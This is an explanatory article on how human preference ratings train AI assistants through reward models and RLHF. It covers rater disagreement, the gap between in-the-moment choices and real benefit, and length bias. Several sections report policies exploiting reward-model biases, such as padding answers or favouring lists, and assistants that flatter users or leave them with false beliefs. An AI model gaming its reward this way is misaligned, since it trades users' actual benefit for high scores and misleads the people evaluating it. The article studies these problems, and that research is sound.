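# Reward-model and preference-data biases: why highly rated AI answers can differ from what users want

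## How human ratings become a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, which are programs that learn to continue text by training on large amounts of it. Continuing a document is a different skill from answering a question well, so developers train the model further on ratings. A rating is any recorded judgement of an answer, such as a choice between two answers, a score or a thumbs-up, and the rater is the person who gives it. The best-known way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

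Raters respond to an answer's length, layout, tone, confidence and agreement with the user as well as to its substance. A model trained on their ratings can learn all of these preferences, sometimes more strongly than the raters held them, and produce answers that score well but serve the user less well. Some of these biases are already in the ratings, while others arise in the reward model, a second model that developers train to predict the ratings and then use in place of the raters.

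### From a choice to a score

In an example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of why raters disagree, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer goes through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. A rater reads both and picks one. The prompt, the two answers and a label recording the rater's choice make up a single item of preference data.

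OpenAI set the pattern for turning ratings into a training signal with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. Then, for about 33,000 other prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. This gathers comparisons quickly, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. To build the reward model, the team took a language model, removed the final layer that picks the next word, and trained it to output a single number, the reward r, for any prompt and answer.

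The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, links these numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. A score difference of 1 predicts that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, a difference of 2 predicts 88%, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves these predictions unchanged because they depend only on the difference, so a score of 4 is informative only when compared with other answers' scores.

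To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, averaged over all the pairs in the data:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores the long necklace answer 1 point higher than the short one. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the rater chose the long answer, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the rater chose the short one. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss, and a choice changes the scores more when the model gave it a lower probability.

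If 70 out of 100 raters choose the longer answer, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' scores is log(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap therefore reflects how consistently raters choose one answer, not how much better that answer is for anyone. An answer that every rater finds slightly better can get a wider gap than one that 70 out of 100 raters find much better.

Developers often discard even the 70–30 split. Zhang and colleagues note that it is standard to collapse several raters' labels into a majority vote, and Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that graded scales ("much better", "slightly better") are commonly reduced to a plain win or loss before training. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority votes and others on every rater's individual label. With both methods, the models predicted a winner about as decisively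 when the raters had disagreed as when they had agreed.

### From the score to the policy

The language model under training has the name policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI gave it some 31,000 fresh prompts with no human labels attached. The policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. No person judged these answers during the training step. The policy's goal is to maximise the average of

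r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the policy has become ten times as likely as its starting model to produce a certain answer, the log ratio is about 2.3. With β at 0.1, that answer loses 0.23 from its reward.

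InstructGPT took much of its method from an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from settling on one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. The penalty limits the policy's drift but doesn't correct the reward model, so optimisation can still enlarge a small bias in the scores.

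Developers can also use preference data without this reinforcement-learning step. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. Its Bradley–Terry loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) note in *One Bias After Another* that RLHF remains popular and that a flaw in a reward model also affects best-of-n selection and the filtering of training data.

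### Who gives the ratings

Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. Developers usually hire them through vendors such as Scale AI, and a smaller contract costs around $500,000. OpenAI screened and hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons from more than 6,400 people, with three to five judging each pair of answers. Raters saw the conversation so far and both answers, chose a point on a six-step scale with no option for a tie, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They were allowed to search the web but not to use a language model. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers.

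Contractors usually rate answers to prompts that someone else wrote. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt intended and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They acknowledged that a contractor's interpretation could differ from what the writer meant.

The time contractors spend on each rating varies with the material. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) timed professional annotators as they chose between two replies in short chatbot conversations. The median choice took 47 to 48 seconds of active work, and explaining it aloud afterwards took several minutes more. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) used deliberately difficult questions and long answers, and recorded about seven minutes (419 seconds) per choice.

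Raters may not read everything in that time. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that 300 crowdworkers had to move the mouse over words to see them. The two replies in a pair averaged about 270 words in total. The crowdworkers reread some of the material in 54% of trials, most often the reply they ended up choosing, and they disproportionately skipped the later parts of replies. A caveat or other content near the end of a reply is therefore less likely to affect the label.

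Public comparison sites collect ratings under looser conditions. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees two answers side by side, and votes for one or declares a tie. Visitors are unpaid, have no training in rating, and can spend as much or as little time as they like.

Users of ordinary products rate answers while doing something else. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked them to choose one. Lambert reproduces one such pair and notes that the two were very close in content. Other products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer, which gives the user nothing to compare it with. Unlike contractors, these users know what they wanted from the answer. Some companies train on users' choices, and others use them only to evaluate their models.

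The last kind of rater is an LLM judge, a language model that receives the prompt, the candidate answers and written instructions, and returns a choice or a score. LLM judges are fast and cheap enough to label whole datasets. GPT-4 provided the labels for two well-known preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. Wang and colleagues caution that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it.

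### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, whose ratings OpenAI kept out of the training data, agreed on 77.3%. These rates are typical of the early work. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, using criteria they had written, they agreed 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 73% is more modest than it looks.

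How often people agree with each other depends heavily on the task. *HEART* (2026) reports 79.5% agreement between people on replies in emotional-support conversations. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, agreement was 56.0%, not far above chance.

People also sometimes contradict their own earlier ratings. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them repeated some of the comparisons three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 repeats. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. If each person had a settled preference but chose against it at random one time in five, we would expect them to favour the same answer 68% of the time. The sample is small, but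 it suggests that some of the disagreement between raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency.

Some published figures are much higher, and filtering explains a good part of this. Statisticians often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which covers NVIDIA's earlier dataset, reports a kappa of 0.465 for initial ratings of helpfulness and 0.706 after the team removed unreliable raters and kept only the three most similar ratings per answer. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* after discarding outlying ratings and pairs with large disagreements. Because that figure describes only the data left after filtering, it is a poor guide to how often two qualified people would choose the same answer from a given pair.

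Most of the discarded disagreement is not error, either. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual labels in two datasets and found that raters had opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, the source of the necklace question, and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while mistakes in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%. On the necklace question, some raters wanted the list of factors and others wanted the two-line reply. Taking a majority vote keeps the preference of the larger group and treats the other as noise.

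Disagreement also limits how well a reward model can predict an individual rater. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of their contractors and tested them on the choices of the rest. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training group and 69.6% of choices by the others, close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another.

LLM judges agree with each other more often than people do. On 300 pairs, *TaP* (2025) found agreement of more than 90% among language models and nearly 80% among people. This agreement can make the models' labels look reliable, but several judges can share a taste that users lack. In *HEART*, models matched people about as often as people matched each other (78.7%), but the rate fell to 61.3% on emotionally ambiguous cases, and where models and people differed, the models leaned towards warm, generic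 sympathy. LLM judgments were also a poor match for those of actual users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A judge with access to the user's stored personal details picked the user's preferred answer 59.6% of the time, even though the test included only pairs on which the user had a strong preference. That experiment tested whether an answer should draw on personal details, which an outsider may be unusually badly placed to judge.

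### Which answer won, but not why

A comparison records which answer won but not why. A rater who picks the 356-word necklace answer may have wanted the detail, liked the numbered list, taken length as a sign of effort, or found one useful point in the middle. The label is identical in all four cases. The reward model is trained to predict these labels from the text, so if winning answers tend to be long, well organised and informative, giving extra score to any of the three properties lowers the loss. Only pairs in which these properties don't all favour the same answer can show which of them the raters cared about. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when the training data mixed pairs reflecting opposite preferences, the models tended to learn spurious cues such as pure text format.

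Asking raters for their reasons has limited value. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort the written justifications of NVIDIA's raters. Qualities close to the official criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, appeared in 90.1% of them, stylistic factors in 5.9%, and factors to do with pleasing the user in 1.4%. The team took this as a sign that its instructions to focus on substance had worked. That may be right, but raters given such instructions have a motive to justify their choices in terms of substance, whatever swayed them. He et al. make a similar point about their own annotators' spoken accounts, which may partly rationalise decisions after the fact. In any case, the standard loss doesn't use raters' reasons, only the two scores and the label.

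## What a rating measures, and what users might want instead

Training treats a rater's choice as evidence of what users want, but "what users want" can mean several things. Suppose a student preparing for a statistics exam asks an AI assistant for help with practice problems. One answer might give complete worked solutions in a friendly tone. Another might give a hint for each problem and leave the rest to the student.

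| Term | Meaning | The student's case |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's choice | The answer a rater picks under the developer's instructions | A contractor picks the worked solutions because they are complete |
| Stated preference | What users say they want, in advance or in general | The student says, "I want to understand this, not copy it" |
| Actual choice | What users pick with the options in front of them | The student picks the worked solutions |
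| Satisfaction | How content users are, during or after use | The student is pleased and gives a thumbs-up |
| Benefit | What the answer does for the user's own goal, measured by an outcome | The student can't solve a similar problem in the exam |
| Reflective endorsement | Whether users still support the answer after thinking it over | After the exam, the student wishes the assistant had given hints |

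Developers can record choices, stated preferences and satisfaction within minutes. To measure benefit, they have to wait for an outcome, and to learn what users endorse on reflection, they have to ask later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which people still support what happened when they judge it by their later preferences. Those preferences can change again, so the answer may depend on when developers ask. Users may also have no settled preference beforehand. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that in new situations people often form their preferences by reflecting, rather than already having them.

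### Hard cases

The worked solutions look like a clear failure only because the student wanted to learn. If the student had just wanted to hand in an assignment for a course they were about to drop, the solutions would have served them well. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". It gives the example of someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. The same conversation and the same thumbs-up can therefore come from a user who got what they wanted or from one who didn't.

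A user may knowingly want flattery, like an amateur poet who is nervous before a reading and asks only for praise. The poet enjoys the flattering answer, goes on stage calmer and has no regrets afterwards. The answer does well on choice, satisfaction, benefit and endorsement, so nothing has gone wrong for this user even if the praise is inaccurate. But if the poet were deciding whether to leave a job to write full-time, the poet's goal would depend on an accurate opinion, even though the request and the pleasure would be the same.

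The nervous poet's rating can still do harm as training data. Unless the reward model learns that the poet had asked for praise, the thumbs-up pushes it towards rewarding flattery for every user.

Other users never find out that an answer failed them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to study more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the assistant. It was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's guidance in ways that didn't reflect their own judgement, such as sending a message it had drafted, and these users often expressed regret. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated different answers, but the pattern suggests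 that users mark an answer down for harm mainly when they notice the harm. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness, because someone who still holds the false belief may endorse the answer that led to it.

### The argument behind training on ratings

Developers who train on ratings rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument with five premises:

1. Raters choose between answers on quality.
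2. Raters stand in for users, so the answers they choose are the ones users would choose.
3. What users choose at once tracks their satisfaction and their benefit.
4. The reward model learns the raters' reasons for choosing, and not something that merely tends to accompany them.
5. Optimisation preserves those reasons, so the policy raises its score by improving in the ways raters cared about.

If all five hold, a policy with a higher reward is a more useful assistant. Each can also fail while the others hold.

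Raters respond to quality, but their disagreements over length showed that they respond to other things too. Checking a claim takes longer than noticing a tidy layout, so a rater with only a minute has a reason to treat the layout as a sign of care.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the ratings used in RLHF typically don't express the raters' own preferences as users. Developers ask raters how well an answer meets criteria such as helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and raters respond with what the paper calls a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement. A rater can therefore rate an answer highly without wanting it, just as a dog-show judge can name the best poodle without wanting to take it home. On this account, RLHF teaches a model an approximation of the standards in the rating instructions rather than aligning it with anyone's preferences.

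This view partly supports the use of hired raters, because a contractor who applies a good standard might serve the student better than the student's own choice would. But a general standard leaves out what a particular user needs, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect reward models built on such judgements to generalise poorly beyond the context in which raters made them. They also show that the question matters. If most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, developers still don't know whether users think it right to build one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers fix the training signal when they collect the ratings, while users and their circumstances keep changing.

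Even if raters and users agreed on average, ratings could still misrepresent what particular groups of users want. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do, so overall opinion is evenly split. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall split right but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

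Developers have a practical reason to assume that immediate choices track benefit. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of many earlier actions led to a result. The student's exam mark arrives weeks later, after dozens of answers, several lectures and perhaps a bad night's sleep. A choice between two answers arrives at once and applies only to those answers, so it is much easier to train on, whether or not it measures benefit.

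The premise about raters' reasons is doubtful because the labels don't establish why raters preferred an answer. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help.

Optimisation can exaggerate raters' preferences even when the reward model has learned them accurately. Suppose raters choose a numbered list over plain text 62% of the time when the content is the same. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an accurate reward model scores the list about half a point higher. With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.1, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies the starting model's odds of writing a list by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148. Training may stop well short of that optimum, but it still pushes the model towards writing lists almost every time, even though raters only mildly prefer them.

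These failures create three gaps. The first is between raters and the reward model, when its scores reward something other than what raters valued. Optimisation can then widen this gap. The second is between raters and users, when the two groups want different things. The third is between immediate choice and benefit, when a contractor or the user picks on the spot an answer that serves the user's goal less well than another would.

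Fixing one gap can leave the others in place. A perfect reward model trained on contractors' choices would still reproduce the contractors' tastes. If users did all the rating themselves, the student would still pick the worked solutions.

### When a taste counts as a bias

A preference for lists or a friendly tone can reflect what users want. Some users follow a list more easily, and some want long answers. Such a preference is a bias when it rewards a spurious feature, one that predicts the rating but, with the rest of the answer unchanged, doesn't bring the answer closer to what the user wants.

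Lamparth and colleagues make this precise. Let R(x, y) be the true reward, meaning the real value of answer y to prompt x, and let φ be a feature such as length. Over a given collection of prompts and answers, φ is spurious if

E[ R(x, y) | x, all other measured features ] does not depend on φ(x, y).

This means that knowing φ doesn't help predict an answer's value when we compare answers to the same prompt that match on every other measured feature. Suppose long answers contain eight useful facts on average and short ones five, and an answer's value depends only on its facts. Length then predicts value, but among answers with the same number of facts the longer ones are no better, so length is spurious. If users also understand fuller explanations more easily, a longer answer can be better even with the same facts, and length is relevant.

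Whether a reward model is biased depends on what we take the true reward to be. A friendly tone may contribute to a student's satisfaction but have no bearing on their exam mark. People may therefore agree about how a reward model behaves but disagree about whether it is biased, because they differ over whether the assistant should serve satisfaction or benefit.

Whether a feature looks relevant also depends on what else researchers measure. If they record length but not the number of facts, length will look relevant because longer answers tend to contain more facts. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their test may classify partly informative features such as length as relevant. They add that preference data alone can't fully separate features that make an answer better from those that merely accompany better answers. That requires stronger evidence, such as experiments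 that change one feature at a time or trusted labels of true quality.

A reward model can also give too much weight to a relevant feature. If users slightly prefer lists but the reward model scores answers with lists much higher, the scores exaggerate a legitimate preference.

### When choices are a poor guide to benefit

A party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a mathematical model of online platforms. The platform in their model aims only to make its users better off, but it mistakenly assumes that people's behaviour reveals what they want.

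In the model, a user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos, and has two sides. The impulsive side, system 1, carries on whenever the current item appeals to it, which happens with probability p. The thoughtful side, system 2, gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. If the user visits at all, the average length of a session and its average net benefit to system 2 are

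length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that system 2 wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. The second covers the items that follow after system 2 has had enough, while system 1 keeps going. The user gains nothing from these and loses W on each. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit |
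|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Appeals more to system 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes roughly double session length, but one doubles the benefit and the other removes most of it. A platform that observes only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps raising p, sessions get longer until p reaches about 0.83, where the net benefit is zero. Beyond that point the user stops visiting, and the platform's measure of success collapses.

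Appealing to impulse isn't always bad in this model. If more tempting items are also more valuable, with v = 2 + 0.8p, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9, where sessions are longest. Until p reaches 0.5, a platform that lengthens sessions by raising p also helps its users. For this reason, Kleinberg and colleagues compare content to party food, where a host can safely keep refilling the salad bowl and shouldn't necessarily ban chips.

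The analogy with ratings is imperfect. A person comparing two answers has to stop and judge, which probably gives system 2 more influence than it has over someone scrolling through videos. But the person still judges before any consequences arrive, and a contractor never experiences them. The model also rests on the assumption that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones, and a guest who thinks the chips were worth it could fairly disagree.

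### Asking users what they want

If choices in the moment can mislead, developers could ask people what they want in general. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested how well such statements match people's choices about email. They used GPT-5 to write 16 scenarios, one for each combination of four properties: whether the email was urgent, the reply would take much effort, the sender was important, and the request was routine. Fifty people who regularly handle work email each compared 15 pairs of scenarios, choosing the email in each pair that they would rather have an AI draft. Afterwards, they ranked the four properties by importance.

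Participants ranked urgency highest, with an average rank of 2.06, and effort close behind at 2.18. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate from participants' choices how strongly they wanted help in each scenario. These estimates, however, had a correlation of 0.597 with effort and about zero with urgency. The correlations with the other two properties were 0.244 each, too weak to distinguish from chance with only 16 scenarios.

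They then tried to predict the choices with three simple rules. A rule based on the stated rankings, with 40% of the weight on urgency, was right 57.7% of the time. Equal weights did slightly better, at 58.9%. A rule based on behaviour, with 55% of the weight on effort and none on urgency, reached 61.3%.

Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails come to mind more easily because they are stressful, and that a deadline sounds like a more professional reason for wanting help than a wish to avoid effort. Consistent with this, participants mentioned urgency in 20.3% of the reasons they gave as they made each choice, but in 66% of their reflections at the end.

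The paper calls the result a "complete preference inversion", which is too strong. Urgency and effort were almost tied in the stated rankings, and only 3.6 percentage points separate the best rule from the worst. The weights in the behavioural rule came from the same participants' choices, which probably makes it look better than it is. A correlation of zero also doesn't show that urgency never mattered. Participants seemed to want help more with urgent routine emails than with urgent novel ones, although this interaction wasn't statistically significant. They were also choosing between imagined emails, not using an assistant at work.

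The researchers recommend that developers learn from what users do rather than what they say. The email study and the platform model address different questions, although this recommendation resembles the party host's mistake. The researchers tested which information best predicts people's choices, and didn't measure whether an AI draft would have helped them. The platform model is about whether people's choices are good for them. A developer who studies behaviour may learn to predict very accurately that students will pick worked solutions without learning anything about their exam results.

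### The paternalism objection

If neither choices nor statements settle what users want, developers might decide for them. Users could reasonably object that they know their own lives, that the developer may be wrong about what is good for them, and that they have a right to make bad choices. A handful of companies would also be deciding what is good for a very large number of people, which is a political worry. Even *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that actively supports human flourishing, warns against training on the outlook of a single group, such as AI researchers in San Francisco.

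Much of the work on bias in ratings doesn't override users. If a reward model favours lists more strongly than raters did, correcting it brings the scores closer to the raters' choices. If contractors like long answers more than users do, giving more weight to users makes the scores better reflect what users prefer. The objection that such corrections are paternalistic has force only when users' immediate choices differ from what benefits them, because the developer would then be acting against what they picked.

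Even there, training on immediate choices favours a student's wish for a pleasant evening over what the same student will want on the day of the exam. That doesn't mean the later judgement should always take priority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider the proposal that AI should satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. They think it works when people change their minds because they have learned something. But preferences can also drift, adapt to what is available, or change because someone deliberately takes up a new way of life. In those cases, neither the earlier nor the later preference is better informed. An assistant might even change its user's preferences in ways that lead the user to approve of it later.

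One reply is to let users decide whether the assistant should challenge them. Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer at least one optional mode optimised for long-term well-being. Users would choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. The student could choose a coach, get hints, and still insist on the full solution. This answers much of the objection, but choosing a mode is itself a stated preference, and the people who would gain most from a coach may be the least likely to choose one.

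A narrower reply relies only on goals the user has already expressed. *Positive Alignment* proposes that models resist short-term preferences when these conflict with the user's stated long-term goals. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing, but also not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should then attempt the fix as requested.

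Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, rather than with any one set of preferences. Such an assistant would not assume it knows what a person values. It would help with a hard choice by informing the person and leaving the decision to them, and it could give someone's values priority over a passing request. Ratings would not define this standard, but they would still provide evidence of whether an answer met it.

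Someone still has to define what a good assistant is, and the paper proposes that everyone with a stake negotiate the standard. Whether that is less paternalistic than a company's own theory of well-being depends on who actually takes part. In many cases, though, the assistant can avoid the dispute by asking what the user wants. It could ask the student whether they want to learn the method or finish the assignment, which a contractor comparing the two answers doesn't know.

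## Length: when a preference for longer answers is a bias

Researchers have studied length more than any other surface feature, partly because a program can count words without understanding them. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) compared the chosen and rejected answers in 14 commonly used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer. They attributed this to human raters' preference for detail. However, some of the datasets use preferences from Reddit users or GPT-4, so the pattern isn't limited to hired raters.

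Preference labels favor longer answers only modestly. In three datasets examined in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), always picking the longer answer matches the label 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports 58% for a test set drawn from Anthropic's dialogue data.

A preference of this size could be entirely reasonable, because better answers are often longer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used pairs of outputs built to differ in quality. The better output was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and people chose it 66.9% of the time, which could reflect a preference for quality or for length. The researchers then reversed which output was longer and asked returning annotators to judge again, but this couldn't isolate a length bias either, because a model that lengthens an output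 may also add useful analysis. Longer answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 votes on a French comparison site.

### A reward for length alone

By 2023, several teams had noticed that RLHF made answers longer, but most had dismissed this as a side effect of the reinforcement-learning algorithm. Singhal and colleagues tested how much of RLHF's apparent improvement came from length. They trained policies based on Llama-7B, a small open model, in three settings. Lengths are in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write.

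| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
| Source of labels | Human raters | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | Automatic: a model wrote one answer to be good and one to be bad |
| Average length before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
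| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To calculate the share of the reward gain not due to length, the researchers grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length bands and compared the average reward within each band. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. Few of the old and new WebGPT answers overlapped in length, so the researchers repeated the test with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the policy closer to its starting point. The share not due to length rose to only 15%. Stack's answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so lengthening them could add less reward.

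They then threw out the reward model and trained the policy on a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens score 0.5. This formula did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons (last row of the table).

LLM judges decided these win rates and may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, these were longer than the answers from length-only training on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of the time. Removing the KL penalty from length-only training also produced longer answers that won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged padding such as repetition, so the policy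 had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

The experiment therefore shows that a higher win rate was poor evidence that a reward model had learned anything beyond length, but not that the extra words were worthless. The trained policies' answers include both improvements and padding. The starting model answered that a magnet could separate paper cups from plastic cups, while the policy trained on WebGPT correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave a single sentence about muscle memory, while the trained policy used about 175 words, mentioned medical conditions and lifestyle changes, and concluded that it was mostly "a matter of choice and comfort".

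Length bias also depends on what raters are judging. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on ratings of harmlessness, and its scores fell slightly as answers got longer. Training a policy on those scores didn't lengthen its answers. A refusal is short and usually harmless, so a longer answer would earn little extra reward.

### Detail and padding

Hu and colleagues propose that the perceived quality of an answer grows with the sum of its *desirability* and its *information mass*. Desirability is the probability that a judge would accept the answer, which depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse. Information mass is the amount of information the answer contains. The researchers measured it with conditional entropy, a statistical quantity that repetition alone doesn't increase.

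To test this, they had GPT-4 answer 805 prompts under various instructions and then judge each result against its ordinary answer. Three copies of the ordinary answer in a row, which added length but no information, lost more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost heavily. Answers won 65.8% of the time when GPT-4 was told to be detailed and 16.0% when it was told to be concise. When 25 technology professionals and researchers judged the same two sets, the results were similar, at 61.6% and 10.8%. Both GPT-4 and people therefore seemed to prefer more information, and length helped mainly by providing it.

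Raters sometimes prefer a longer answer for a good reason. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tests what AI assistants leave out when they believe the user likes short answers. In one example, a user with an attached garage asks where to set up a generator out of the rain. One answer is "Under an eave or awning." Another runs to 333 words and opens with a warning never to run the generator indoors or in an attached garage, where carbon monoxide could kill. Nothing in the short answer is false, but it omits this warning, which the user badly needs. Most of the rest of the long answer is unnecessary. In another test, the same model warned the user about distance in an answer of 23 words. A rater who sees only the 5-word and 333-word answers should choose the long one, but a reward model trained on that choice could wrongly learn to score the 23-word answer below the 333-word one.

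In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the prompt gives a tweet that calls a woman an idiot and asks whether it is offensive. One answer is padded to more than 500 words with discussion of context, language and possible harm, and another is much shorter. GPT-4 chose the long answer, but people chose the short one because such a simple question didn't call for an essay.

Information mass can't tell these two cases apart, since it counts facts that the user doesn't need along with those they do. The limits of the idea also show up when answers get very long. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers in five length ranges and again used GPT-4 to compare them with its ordinary answers:

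| Requested length (words) | Average length (words) | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Each extra 200 words or so adds less information than the last, and beyond about 700 words the win rate falls even though information still rises. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, for example because very long answers become less consistent. If so, desirability depends on length, even though their definition requires the two to be independent. Separating desirability from information is still useful, because word count alone doesn't show whether an answer contains more information or whether the additions make it better.

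### Correcting for length without ignoring it

Early corrections treated length as a bias to remove. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) trained a small second model alongside the reward model to absorb the effect of length, then discarded the small model before training the policy. Other researchers balanced the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones.

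Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that people often want detail, and that how much depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old may want a full one, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA similarly told raters to judge verbosity against what the prompt called for, so two answers of equal length could get different scores.

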